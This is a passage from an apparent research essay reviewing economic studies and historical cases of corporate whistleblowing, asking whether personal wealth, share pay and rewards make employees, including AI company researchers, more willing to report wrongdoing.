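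The reform stopped an estimated 307 people from filing charges, while 778 did file. That would be 28% of potential charges, or about 4% for each $1,000 cut from the maximum benefit. The estimate assumes that none of the unfiled charges would have had merit. If some would have, the true number is higher.

Recessions provide a second test, because fired workers then have more trouble finding another job. At the height of the Great Recession, Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" were 150% above their January 2004 level, but the number of charges hardly changed. The searches are an imperfect measure of harassment, because managers and students look up the phrase too. The merit rate also rose slightly in recessions, by about 1.5 percentage points on the highest estimate when unemployment went from 4.5% to 10%. Dahl and Knepper published the final version of the study in the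 *American Economic Review* in March 2026.

Legal protection can also reduce what a worker risks by reporting. In the late twentieth century, many US states barred employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, attribute 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to this change. They measured injuries rather than reports, so some of the improvement may have come from employers taking more care because they expected complaints.

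### The employees who expose fraud

Dyck and colleagues started with known frauds and looked at who had exposed them. They read about 800 news articles on each of 216 cases, covering every US company with more than $750 million in assets that faced a serious shareholder lawsuit over alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004. In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

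Fraud on this scale is hard to commit without several employees knowing, so 17% is low. It may slightly understate how often employees expose fraud, because an employee's secret tip to a journalist would appear in the data as a newspaper story. Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, is not counted either, because the *Wall Street Journal* had already raised the alarm.

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies bill the government for much of their work, and the False Claims Act gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Other features of healthcare could explain the difference, so Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees in regulated industries in general were more likely to speak up and whether flatter management hierarchies mattered. The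 difference remained after both checks. Baseless lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, which is evidence against the worry that rewards attract false accusations.

The percentages imply only about seven employee whistleblowers in some 17 healthcare cases, though. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) provide firmer evidence in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They found that people filed more lawsuits under the act after appeal courts increased the financial incentives.

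A reward can offset what an employee loses by speaking, though it does not reduce the loss itself, and few employees not covered by the False Claims Act could expect one in those years. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit by betting against its shares until he realised that this broke the rules on insider trading. He then offered his information to a professional investor, a newspaper, the government and a lawyer who was suing the company. Only the lawyer paid him, through a small consulting contract.

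Some of the employees had little left to lose. In 29% of the cases where the whistleblower's name is known, there was also a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether these people had been fired for raising the problem internally or had exposed the company in revenge. A company that dismisses a critic also removes her financial reason to keep quiet, unless it still controls shares she has earned. In 35% of cases the whistleblower seems to have wanted to avoid being held liable for the fraud, and that reason to speak grows with how much a person owns.

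Many others hid their identity to reduce the chance of punishment. The paper gives the share as 45% in one place and 37% in another. The bond model would predict this, since a forfeit deters people less when the employer cannot tell whom to punish.

Legal protection appears to have done little in this sample. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues concluded that the act had not made employees more willing to come forward. They suggest that keeping one's job does little to make up for being ostracised, and is worth nothing if the company goes bankrupt. The fall gives no sign that the protection worked, but it is only weak evidence that it failed, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. That rise alone would have reduced employees' share to about 15%, even if they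 had exposed as many frauds as before.

### From $7,000 to $10 million

None of these studies measured how rich the whistleblowers were. Dyck and colleagues came closest to testing wealth in shares. They found no sign that people with a financial stake in a company, such as its investors and the analysts who advise them, were especially likely to expose fraud. The result stayed the same when they added to this group employees of companies where the average worker's options were worth more than $6,699.

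This result counts against the theory. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, an experimental paper, sets out both the theory and the opposite view, that employees who own shares will report wrongdoing to protect the company's long-term value. The result does not show that options silence people, because the test combined employees with investors, auditors and analysts. Also, $6,699 is very little by the standards of AI companies. A researcher with $10 million in shares holds about 1,500 times as much.

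The research on benefits has the same problem of scale. A worker with $3,000 in savings might expect $14,000 in benefits if she is fired. Halving the benefits would reduce what she has to live on from $17,000 to $10,000. If only proportional changes matter, as with logarithmic utility, the equivalent loss for a researcher with $10 million in cash would be about $4.1 million. An extra $7,000 would make almost no difference to the researcher.

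These studies examine workers who would struggle to pay the rent if they lost their jobs, and most AI researchers are already much better off than that. The studies support part of the claim that wealth frees people, since they suggest that someone who has sold $10 million of shares has escaped a fear that silences many ordinary workers. But a well-paid engineer with a year's salary in the bank has largely escaped that fear too, and the studies give no reason to expect her tenth million to embolden her as much as her first $100,000 did.

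Savings also protect a worker less directly than unemployment benefits do. She receives benefits because she has been fired, so each dollar offsets part of the loss, but she has her savings whether or not she speaks. If a researcher would forfeit a $2 million grant, another $1 million in the bank makes the loss easier to bear but no smaller. The closest equivalent to unemployment benefits would be a contract under which her shares kept vesting after a dismissal. By this reasoning, $1 million promised on those terms should encourage dissent more than $1 million in cash.

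The benefit studies also measured the effect of a single change. North Carolina's workers lost part of their financial cushion while their jobs paid the same as before. At a fast-growing AI company, a researcher's cash and her unvested grant tend to rise together, and the cash makes her bolder while the grant makes her more cautious. Neither the benefit studies nor the study of options shows which effect is larger. A more direct test would match complaints to records of personal wealth, for instance by checking whether people who win large lottery prizes become more likely to report their employers.

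### From broken rules to lawful risks

Everyone in these studies alleged something illegal. Workers who complained about an unguarded machine or a manager's harassment could also hope to benefit personally, because an inspector might order a repair or the employer might pay compensation. A researcher who warns that a lawful AI system could cause a catastrophe has no such prospect. In Dahl and Knepper's model, her chance of winning is close to zero, so the left side is also close to zero and she speaks only if she values doing so for its own sake.

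Money to fall back on would still lower the cost on the right side of the inequality, so it should make her more willing to speak, but it may not be enough on its own. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often doubt that a regulator will investigate. A researcher worried about a lawful risk often has good grounds for the same doubt, because there may be no agency with the power to act on her report.

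Lawful risks are also harder to be sure of than fraud. An accountant who conceals a false invoice knows it is false, so her stock options can only influence whether she reports it. An AI researcher has to judge how likely a disaster is, so her shares may affect what she believes as well as what she says. If so, the study of options at misreporting companies could understate how much share pay reduces warnings about AI.

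The results should apply best to researchers whose complaints resemble the ones in the data. An employee who reports a skipped safety test under California's SB 53, or a misleading prospectus to the SEC, is alleging a breach of law to an agency that can investigate. If she has little cash, a few months' living expenses could plausibly determine whether she reports.

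## Experiments on share pay and the decision to report wrongdoing

Companies do not choose their share plans at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of share pay on whistleblowing from the effects of other differences between employers. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people different kinds of pay, describing the same fraud to everyone, and asking who would report it. But they have to use invented frauds or very small sums.

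### Shares that managers cannot sell yet

Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared restricted stock, which managers cannot sell yet, with stock they can sell at once. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report wrongdoing if whistleblowers could expect a large cash reward, but could make them less likely to report it otherwise.

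A manager with unrestricted stock may prefer to keep quiet about fraud until he has sold it. If his stock is restricted, he will still hold it when the price falls, so he may want a large reward before he reports the fraud and causes that fall.

Later work sometimes summarizes this result as showing that unrestricted stock discourages reporting, but for AI researchers the reward matters just as much as the restriction. The Dodd-Frank Act offers large rewards for reporting securities violations to the SEC. A researcher who warns about a lawful danger can expect no reward, so her position is closer to that of the managers whom restricted stock may have made less likely to report. During a lock-up, she is in much the same position even if her shares have vested, because she cannot sell them yet.

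The effect of vesting may also depend on whether the company is public. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that longer vesting periods tended to go with more whistleblowing at public companies and less at private ones. If the same holds for AI companies, long vesting would discourage whistleblowing at OpenAI while it stays private, but encourage it at Anthropic, which went public in November 2026.

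### Options that vest tomorrow or in four years

*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a working paper by Andrea Scheetz, Joseph Wall and Aaron Wilson, reports an experiment with 211 participants, mostly managers and executives, who had all received stock options from an employer. Each participant read about a department manager who discovers that his division head is inflating profits by recording expenses as assets. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay.

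The company's shares trade at $30. Some participants read that the options had an exercise price of $20, and others read that it was $40, which would make the options worthless for now. A quarter of the options would vest either the next day or in four years, and the rest in yearly steps after that. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous website.

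| First options vest | Exercise price $20 (valuable) | Exercise price $40 (worthless for now) |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People about to collect valuable options were the most willing to report, though they should have been the least willing if options worked simply as golden handcuffs. Scheetz and colleagues explain the pattern with a psychological theory that people think concretely about things that are near and more abstractly, and more morally, about things that are distant. On this account, someone with valuable options vesting tomorrow sees clearly what the fraud could cost him, while someone whose options are distant and worthless is free to act on principle. The theory holds that people in the other two groups think less clearly and are slower to act.

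The data support this only weakly. The score of 5.80 is not significantly higher than the two lowest scores. An unadjusted two-tailed test of the overall pattern across the four groups gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value falls to about 0.02 when Scheetz and colleagues adjust for experience, self-interest and people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. But the pay terms alone explain less than 2% of the variation in answers. A control group of 216 people without options averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders, which was not a significant difference either. This fits poorly with the archival finding that companies whose staff stayed silent about misreporting had granted more options.

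Participants whose options were about to vest also said whether they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud. About 65% would, and 85% of the people asked knew that this was insider trading. The high score among people with valuable options vesting tomorrow may therefore include some who planned to sell first and report afterwards. But people with worthless options were just as willing to sell, although exercising those options would have lost them $10 a share. Some of them probably hadn't understood the pay terms. At least a fifth of all participants first answered a question about the size of the option pay incorrectly.

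Every group scored above 5 out of 7, so most people said they would probably report. The small number of harassment charges suggests that real workers report far less often, probably because accusing a boss is much harder than ticking a box on a survey.

Because the website was anonymous, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether people would risk dismissal. It mainly tests whether they worry about the share price.

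### Reporting a fraud to protect one's own shares

An employee who has to hold her shares for years can be better off financially if she exposes a fraud early. Suppose the shares trade at $30 and hers vest in four years. If she reports the fraud now, the price falls to $24 and she eventually sells at that price. If she keeps quiet, the fraud grows, and there is a probability q that it comes out before she can sell and the price falls to $10. Otherwise she sells at $30. She then gets an average of 30 − 20q dollars a share by keeping quiet, so she does better by reporting if q is above 0.3. If her shares vested tomorrow, she could keep quiet and sell at $30, and she would have no financial reason to report.

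On this reasoning, long vesting can encourage reporting, as *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* found at public companies. But the reasoning assumes she keeps her job. If there is a one-in-four chance that the company identifies her, fires her and cancels the grant, reporting is worth only $18 a share, and q has to be above 0.6. The options experiment also gives the reasoning little support, because people with valuable options four years from vesting were among the least willing to report.

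This reasoning applies poorly to a warning about danger to outsiders. Accounting fraud eventually costs the company's shareholders money, so a long-term shareholder has reason to stop it. An unsafe AI system may mostly hurt people who own no shares in the company. Suppose a researcher's public warning would delay a product, prevent a possible accident and lower the share price by 5%, from $30 to $28.50. If she stays silent, there is a 2% chance that the accident happens before her shares vest and halves the price. Her expected loss is $0.30 a share if she stays silent and $1.50 if she speaks. Her shares give her a reason to speak only if she thinks the chance of an accident before they vest is above 10%.

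An employee loses no money if an accident happens after she has sold her shares, or if nobody traces the harm back to the company. Long vesting may still encourage her to warn about a flaw that could ruin the company within a few years, such as a security hole that would let thieves copy its models. For slower or more widely spread dangers, it mostly adds to what she would lose by speaking up.

### Cash rewards and public approval

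*Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) reviews four kinds of whistleblowing study. One is the economic game, in which researchers ask people to give up real money. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a game in which the harm falls on outsiders. Its 471 participants were students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some played members of the public, and the rest played members of small firms, each with a manager and two employees.

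In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, a manager could break the law to double a fund that the firm's members shared. This benefited the employees but cost each member of the public $1. An employee could report the manager, which cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7 but did not repay the public. In some sessions, whistleblowers received $5, for a net gain of $2.50. In some sessions, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that law-breaking cost it money.

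| What the public knew and could do | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its loss, could not respond | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of its loss, could send faces | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of its loss, could not respond | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of its loss, could send faces | 18% | 57% |

Without a reward, about one in six employees would pay to report a manager whose crime had made them richer, so they evidently valued reporting for its own sake. With a reward, more than half still didn't report, even though they would have gained money by doing so. Loyalty may explain some of this reluctance, because employees who had earned more through their teammates' work in an earlier task were less likely to report.

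Rewards raised reporting sharply except when the public knew of its loss but could not respond. Butler and colleagues speculate that employees in that case may have already felt a moral duty to report visible harm, and that the offer of money weakened it. When the public could respond, the reward and the chance of approval worked well together, although the researchers had expected the same problem there because a paid whistleblower might look greedy.

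The prospect of public judgment tended to discourage reporting when the public did not know it was losing money. A researcher who warns about a disaster that has not happened may face a similarly unaware public, and usually gets no reward. The closest match in the table is the group where only 9% would report, but that is two people out of 22, so it is weak evidence.

The sums are also tiny. Resigning would cost Ruth, the invented researcher with $2.4 million in unvested options, about a million times what these students would give up. The students chose before they knew whether their manager had broken the law, and only 8% of managers did.

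Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, ran a similar experiment in which managers could withhold money meant for charity. According to Butler and colleagues, more altruistic employees were more likely to report managers who did so. Differences in character may therefore explain some of the variation that people attribute to wealth.

Other studies have also mostly found that money encourages reporting. Barros (2024), in *Examining incentive contracts for whistleblowing intentions*, reviewed 35 papers, mainly experiments, and found that most results for cash incentives were positive and significant. But *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay* found that cash increased people's trust in their organisation, and with it their intention to report, only when the threat of retaliation was low. A bonus for raising concerns may therefore do little to encourage reporting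 if the company can also cancel its staff's shares.

Offering a reward for reporting wrongdoing can make people who do not qualify for it less likely to report. *Who Gets Stitches?* (Sommerfeldt, 2021) describes an experiment by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg in which participants learned of a reward but the fraud was too small to earn it. They were less willing to report than people who had not heard of a reward. Rewards for reporting securities fraud could conceivably have the same effect on a researcher with a safety concern.

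A whistleblower gets a reward only by reporting, so a reward differs from wealth they already have. None of these experiments gave some participants a windfall first and then compared how readily they and the other participants reported. The experiments show that people respond to the financial consequences of reporting, but they do not test whether a researcher with $10 million in the bank is freer to speak than one with $100,000.

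### How colleagues treat a whistleblower

Sommerfeldt measured what a whistleblower loses at work apart from money. He asked 227 business students to imagine installing lawn sprinklers for a landscaping company. In the scenario, one member of their team had reported another for misconduct, and the company had removed the offender. The students then divided their remaining 30 hours among working with the whistleblower, working with an uninvolved colleague, and working alone.

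Participants chose to spend 12.3 hours with the uninvolved colleague and 9.3 with the whistleblower. When the whistleblower had received a $300 reward, they chose to spend only 7.8 hours with him, because they thought him more selfish. By the same logic, a researcher who gives up shares to speak out should seem less selfish than one who profits from doing so, although Sommerfeldt did not test this.

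Keeping the whistleblower's name secret spread the distrust to colleagues who had not made the report. Students who did not know which colleague had reported gave each colleague about 10.3 hours, well below the 12.5 hours that an uninvolved colleague got when the name was known. Many of these students may simply have split their time evenly because they had no better basis for dividing it. Cooperation was also lower when the name was secret in a second experiment, which used a larger team and a different measure of cooperation.

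People may avoid whistleblowers even when they have nothing to hide. In *Nobody likes a rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2013), participants in an experiment could report group members who lied for money. Groups that could choose their own members generally shunned people who had reported lies, even when nobody in the group lied. If AI companies hire this way, a researcher who reports her employer could have trouble finding another job, even at a company that does nothing wrong. Liquid wealth would let her do without the job, but her former colleagues might still not want to work with her.

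Earlier research that Sommerfeldt reviews found that people ostracised a whistleblower less when the company clearly supported reporting. In his own experiment, the fictional employer asked all its staff to report misconduct, but the whistleblower still lost about three hours.

Managers may also change how they treat their staff. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) had managers and employees play a trust game after the manager had a chance to embezzle money. Their results suggest that protecting whistleblowers could deter embezzlement, but could also damage cooperation if the protection makes reporting more likely.

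*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model in which a manager who finds a safety flaw decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it to outsiders. If the reward for reporting is too large, the manager may keep the flaw secret, and it may never get fixed. Something similar could happen at an AI company if a manager thinks rich employees can afford to go public. The manager may tell them less, so they may not learn of dangers they would otherwise report.

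## What speaking out cost insiders in tobacco, finance and social media

Whistleblowers outside AI have seldom been rich, so their losses show what a researcher's money would need to cover. An insider who speaks out can lose pay, run up legal bills, face a claim for damages and be unable to find work in her field. Savings protect her well against only some of these losses.

### What False Claims Act whistleblowers lost

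Under the False Claims Act, people report fraud against the US government by filing a lawsuit on its behalf, which leaves a court record. Dey and colleagues obtained data on 5,138 such suits filed between 1994 and 2012, and traced up to 1,168 of the employees who brought them.

Most of these employees reported retaliation. They alleged that their companies had fired them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16% and demoted them in about 6%. Only 21% of cases involved no reported retaliation. The figures come from the employees' own court papers, and someone suing her employer has reason to describe its conduct harshly. But Dyck and colleagues, who looked only at large corporate frauds, found an even worse record. Of their 17 employee whistleblowers, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

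Dey and colleagues compared each whistleblower with a coworker of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500, and the gap was still there ten years after they filed. In the short term, they were also more likely to have court judgments and creditors' claims against them. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, and outcomes such as divorce did not differ meaningfully.

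*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos's summary of the research, reports that most of the cost fell on ordinary staff, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much. Managers may have found new jobs more easily, or some may have lost a lot of pay but had enough savings to stay in their homes. The researchers could not see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. On this measure, a manager whose salary halved would show no loss if she kept her house, while a nurse who had to move somewhere cheaper would.

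The career records look fairly encouraging. Dey and colleagues found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average they had a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to a job as good as their old one or better. Only 10% took a worse job, and another 21% became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 42% worked in a different industry. These figures may overstate how well whistleblowers fared, because people whose careers collapsed are probably less likely to keep their profiles up to date.

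Whistleblowers could expect an award of about $140,000, enough to replace $6,500 a year for more than two decades. But most probably received nothing, because fewer than 30% of the suits led to a settlement. If the $140,000 is an average over all suits and a quarter of the suits led to an award, the winners received an average of about $560,000 each.

Whistleblowers also wait years for the money. A suit typically stays secret for about two years while the Justice Department investigates, and the litigation that followed took another 1.3 years on average. A lawyer who works for a share of the award can spare the whistleblower legal bills, but the whistleblower still has to cover living expenses while waiting.

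She also can't discuss the case in public while it is secret, or the court can dismiss it. The act therefore rewards confidential reports and discourages public warnings, at least for the first couple of years. An AI researcher who wanted to stop a product launch might have to choose between seeking the award and warning the public.

### Larger awards and more reports

Between 1994 and 2007, three federal appeals courts made these suits more lucrative. One, which covers California and other western states, stopped the government from vetoing settlements in cases it had not joined. Another let whistleblowers recover more than the damages they had first alleged, and the third allowed penalties far above the government's losses. Each ruling applied only in that court's region, so Dey and colleagues could compare the number of suits there and elsewhere.

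Filings rose by 6.9% in the affected courts and did not fall in others, so whistleblowers do not seem to have simply moved their cases to courts with larger awards. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average allegation, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. These increases are evidence against the common worry that bigger awards mainly attract baseless claims. Employees remained as likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

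The rise is modest, though. The prospect of a larger award added about seven suits for every 100 that people would have filed for the smaller one. Many who kept quiet presumably had reasons that more money did not change.

The SEC's awards under the Dodd-Frank Act are similar, paying between 10% and 30% of the money the regulator collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Suppose Ruth, the invented researcher with $2.4 million in unvested options, shows the SEC that her company misled investors, and the SEC collects $20 million. Her award would be between $2 million and $6 million, which could more than replace her options. But if she thought her chance of success was only one in four, the expected value of her award would be at most $1.5 million.

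### Heavier losses among people who lost their jobs

A British survey found much larger losses. For *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny and Fotaki questioned 92 whistleblowers in 2018, most of whom lived in the United States or Britain. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council funded the survey.

| | False Claims Act study | ESRC survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Employees who had filed suits, including some who suffered no retaliation | People no longer in their old role because of what they disclosed |
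| How researchers found them | Court files | Advocacy groups, then personal contacts |
| Time out of work | About one year | Three and a half years, among those who had a spell without work |
| Average yearly loss | $5,500 to $6,500 in income | $32,580 in lost income and other costs |

The gap probably comes mostly from who took part. Suppose that out of 100 whistleblowers, 20 lose $32,500 a year and 80 lose nothing. The average loss across all 100 is $6,500. But if only those 20 have lost their jobs and gone to a support group for help, a survey of the group will show an average loss of $32,500.

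The two studies also counted different losses. Kenny and Fotaki included legal bills, health care and retraining as well as lost pay, while the neighbourhood data in the other study miss many losses. Kenny and Fotaki suspect that their figures are too low, because people in touch with advocacy groups may have more support than most whistleblowers. The figures may be too low for whistleblowers who lose their jobs, but the survey was not designed to describe those who keep their jobs.

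Even in this group, the losses varied widely. Of the 60 people who gave their earnings before and after speaking out, 40 earned less afterwards and 11 earned more. Those who reported lower earnings had lost an average of $634,936 in total since they spoke out. Of the 40 people who gave a figure for their legal bills, 17 had spent less than £10,000, but ten had spent more than £100,000 (about $132,000), including two who had spent more than £1 million. Lawyers had waived some or all of their fees for 14 of the 48 people who answered that question.

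Kenny and Fotaki also interviewed 58 whistleblowers, and only three had no trouble paying the costs that followed. Two of the three were of retirement age and financially comfortable. Others said mounting costs pushed them and their lawyers to settle with the employer when they had wanted to keep fighting to stop the wrongdoing. This is good evidence for part of the claim that wealth frees people, because a lack of money made some whistleblowers stop, although having money did not necessarily make anyone speak out.

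By these standards, Ruth's $360,000 in cash is not much. If she spends $132,000 on lawyers and $100,000 a year on living costs, she will run out in a little over two years, well before the end of the survey's average spell out of work. A colleague with $10 million in cash could pay the same bills for decades. The colleague would give up more pay, $1.75 million over three and a half years without a $500,000 salary, but she could afford that too.

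### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco lawyers

Jeffrey Wigand ran research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which paid him about $300,000 a year and fired him in March 1993. The company later accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement and suspended his severance benefits. He signed a stricter agreement, largely because his daughter was seriously ill and the family needed the health insurance. By 1995 he was a schoolteacher in Louisville on about a tenth of his old salary, according to Marie Brenner's 1996 Vanity Fair profile.

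That year he told the television programme 60 Minutes, and then a court in Mississippi, what he knew about the company's handling of nicotine and its health risks. Brown & Williamson sued him and had investigators go through his past. His marriage ended. In 1997 the company dropped its suit as part of the industry's proposed settlement with US states. A year later the industry agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

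Wigand had lost most of his income before he spoke publicly, and he had no fortune to fall back on. The health insurance had kept him quiet for a while, much as an unvested grant might. But a lawyer, Richard Scruggs, represented him for free. Scruggs was also suing the tobacco companies on behalf of Mississippi for a share of the winnings. Wigand's evidence made that case more valuable, so Scruggs had a financial reason to protect him. CBS, which broadcast 60 Minutes, also agreed to cover Wigand if his former employer sued him for libel.

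Wigand received no part of the settlement. Lawyers working for free could deal with the lawsuit, but he never went back to a corporate research job.

### Two insiders in finance

Eileen Foster led fraud investigations at the mortgage lender Countrywide and found that employees were falsifying loan documents. Bank of America bought Countrywide in July 2008 and fired her that September. She refused a severance agreement that would have required her silence. In September 2011 the US Labor Department found that the bank had retaliated against her illegally and ordered it to reinstate her and pay about $930,000 in lost wages, interest, damages and legal fees. The bank disputed the finding.

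The Labor Department investigated Foster's complaint, so she did not have to finance a full trial to get a ruling. But she went three years without her old salary, after turning down money that would have helped. The $930,000 compensated her for how the bank had treated her and included no reward for exposing the fraud.

Bradley Birkenfeld did much better financially, but he also went to prison. He was an American banker at UBS in Geneva who helped wealthy clients hide money from the US tax authorities. He complained inside the bank in 2005, resigned, and took his information to the US government in 2007. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the criminal case against it. Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiracy because he had helped a client evade tax and had not been open with prosecutors about it. He served about two and a half years of a 40-month sentence. In September 2012, weeks after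 his release, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) awarded him $104 million.

Congress strengthened the IRS award programme in December 2006, a few months before Birkenfeld approached the authorities, so the prospect of an award may well have influenced him. It cannot explain his internal complaint a year earlier. He was imprisoned for his part in the fraud, so his sentence is a poor guide to what an honest bystander risks. His award was also not typical of what whistleblowers gain.

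Lawyers will work for a share of the proceeds only if they expect some. Scruggs could hope for a share of what the tobacco companies paid Mississippi, and Birkenfeld's information led to taxes the government could collect. A researcher who warns that a lawful AI system is dangerous can offer a lawyer nothing comparable, so she depends more on her own savings or on donors.

### Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen at Facebook

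Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, spent much of her time finding fake accounts that governments and politicians used to mislead voters. Facebook fired her in September 2020, citing her performance. BuzzFeed News reported that she turned down $64,000 in severance because accepting it meant promising not to disparage the company. On her last day she posted a long memo to her colleagues, and in 2021 she went public with documents and interviews.

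Her refusal cost her $64,000, plus whatever pay and unvested shares she lost when she was dismissed. Someone who has worked for a large technology company for a few years can often manage without that money, but an ordinary worker with no savings would find the offer much harder to turn down, because it might cover more than a year's expenses.

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, and testified before the Senate that October. She told the New York Times that she had no immediate money worries because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

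Her account is the clearest support in these cases for the claim that wealth frees people to speak. Her money came from outside Facebook, so the company could not cancel it. But she also had help from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal group that represented her, and from an organisation funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, which assisted with her public work in Europe. Her investments could pay her living costs while others covered much of the rest, so it is hard to say whether she would have acted without the investments.

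Facebook disputed Haugen's conclusions but did not sue her. She could eventually have received an SEC award, but such awards often take years, so she could not have planned to live on one.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams's shares and her arbitration

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of public policy at Facebook, and her case comes closest to that of an AI researcher because much of what she stood to lose was in shares. In *Complaint*, her court filing against Facebook's parent company, Meta, Wynn-Williams (2026) explains why she stayed until 2017 despite serious doubts about the company's conduct in China and Myanmar. Leaving would have meant losing unvested shares that her young family relied on and endangering her health insurance and immigration status, and she was recovering from a nearly fatal childbirth. The shares were one of several reasons she stayed, and she had a legal reason to stress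 them all when she described them years later.

She also kept quiet when, she alleges, her manager harassed her. In February 2016 she received the highest rating open to her and a discretionary share grant at the top of the range, and she describes her silence as a strategy that was working. Good work might have earned her the same grant anyway. Still, her account illustrates how a company's control over the next grant can discourage complaints even from someone who has no plans to leave.

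Facebook dismissed her on 24 August 2017, a few weeks after its investigators had cleared the manager. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that she had made misleading and unfounded allegations. Two weeks after her dismissal, she signed a severance agreement that forbade disparaging comments. She says she had no real choice, because she needed the health insurance and the right to reclaim money she had spent on executives' travel. At a later court hearing, Meta's side stressed that she had accepted $780,000 and agreed to arbitrate disputes, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

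| Kind of loss | Amount | Lost or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | 13,167 units, worth about $2.2 million at the 2017 share price and $8 million in June 2026 | Lost on dismissal |
| Work expenses she had paid herself | $310,953 | Unpaid, according to her |
| Damages for breaking the agreement | $50,000 for each breach, plus further damages and some of her book income | Claimed by Meta |
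| Penalties for breaking the arbitrator's order | $1,500 for each violation, plus Meta's legal fees | Claimed by Meta |
| Fees from talks and book promotion | No total given | Lost, according to her |

The agreement kept her from speaking fully for years. She says she changed her mind partly because Meta announced in 2018 that it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, and told shareholders in 2022 that it did not require staff to stay silent about harassment. By then she was running a technology programme at an Australian charity, so her work did not depend on the industry's approval. In April 2024 she filed a 78-page report with the SEC, and in March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*.

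Meta began arbitration four days before the book came out. On 12 March 2025 an emergency arbitrator barred Wynn-Williams from promoting it or criticising the company, whether or not she believed her statements were true. She had not appeared at the hearing, and alleges that Meta sent the notice to an email address it knew she no longer used. The arbitrator had no power to stop the book because the publisher had never signed the severance agreement. It became a bestseller, but Wynn-Williams still bore the financial risk of her disclosures.

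She testified to the Senate in April 2025. In her lawsuit, she accuses Meta of monitoring her public appearances, according to *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026). She has turned down hundreds of invitations to discuss the book. In May 2026 she sat through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales without speaking, and Meta then asked the arbitrator for further penalties because of the event. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the order was still in force in early December and quotes her fear of being "crushed and bankrupted".

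Doctorow (2026), in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, puts Meta's demand at $111 million, which would mean 2,220 breaches at $50,000 each. An arbitrator may award far less or nothing, but a demand of that size can frighten someone long before any ruling. Wynn-Williams says she does not have the millions Meta wants.

Wealth protects a whistleblower least when a company sues her for breaking a non-disparagement agreement. If she has $200,000, she can go bankrupt and lose roughly that amount, so the company recovers little. With $20 million in cash she can hire better lawyers, but the company could win far more from her. A rich researcher who has signed such an agreement may therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit than a poor one, even though she can afford to fight it for longer, so liquid wealth is most useful to researchers who never signed.

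### The insiders missing from the record

Famous cases overstate the typical loss. Wigand's story became a Hollywood film, but journalists seldom cover an employee who reports false invoices and finds a similar job a year later. Even court records leave out some of the people who lost least. About 2,500 False Claims Act suits from the period that Dey and colleagues studied were still secret, in some cases because the whistleblower still worked for the company and had persuaded the judge not to reveal the suit.

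People who knew about wrongdoing and said nothing are missing from the records, and they may have had more to lose. Suppose two colleagues discover the same fraud, one with $100,000 in unvested shares and the other with $2 million. If only the first reports it, the records will include only the $100,000 loss, and a researcher who relies on them will underestimate the potential loss that kept the second quiet.

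The same gap makes it hard to tell from these cases whether wealth encourages disclosure. Haugen had money and spoke out, but nobody knows how many of her colleagues had just as much money, saw the same documents and kept quiet. A 2023 count of Facebook's whistleblowers would also have missed Wynn-Williams, who did not file her report with the SEC until almost seven years after she left.

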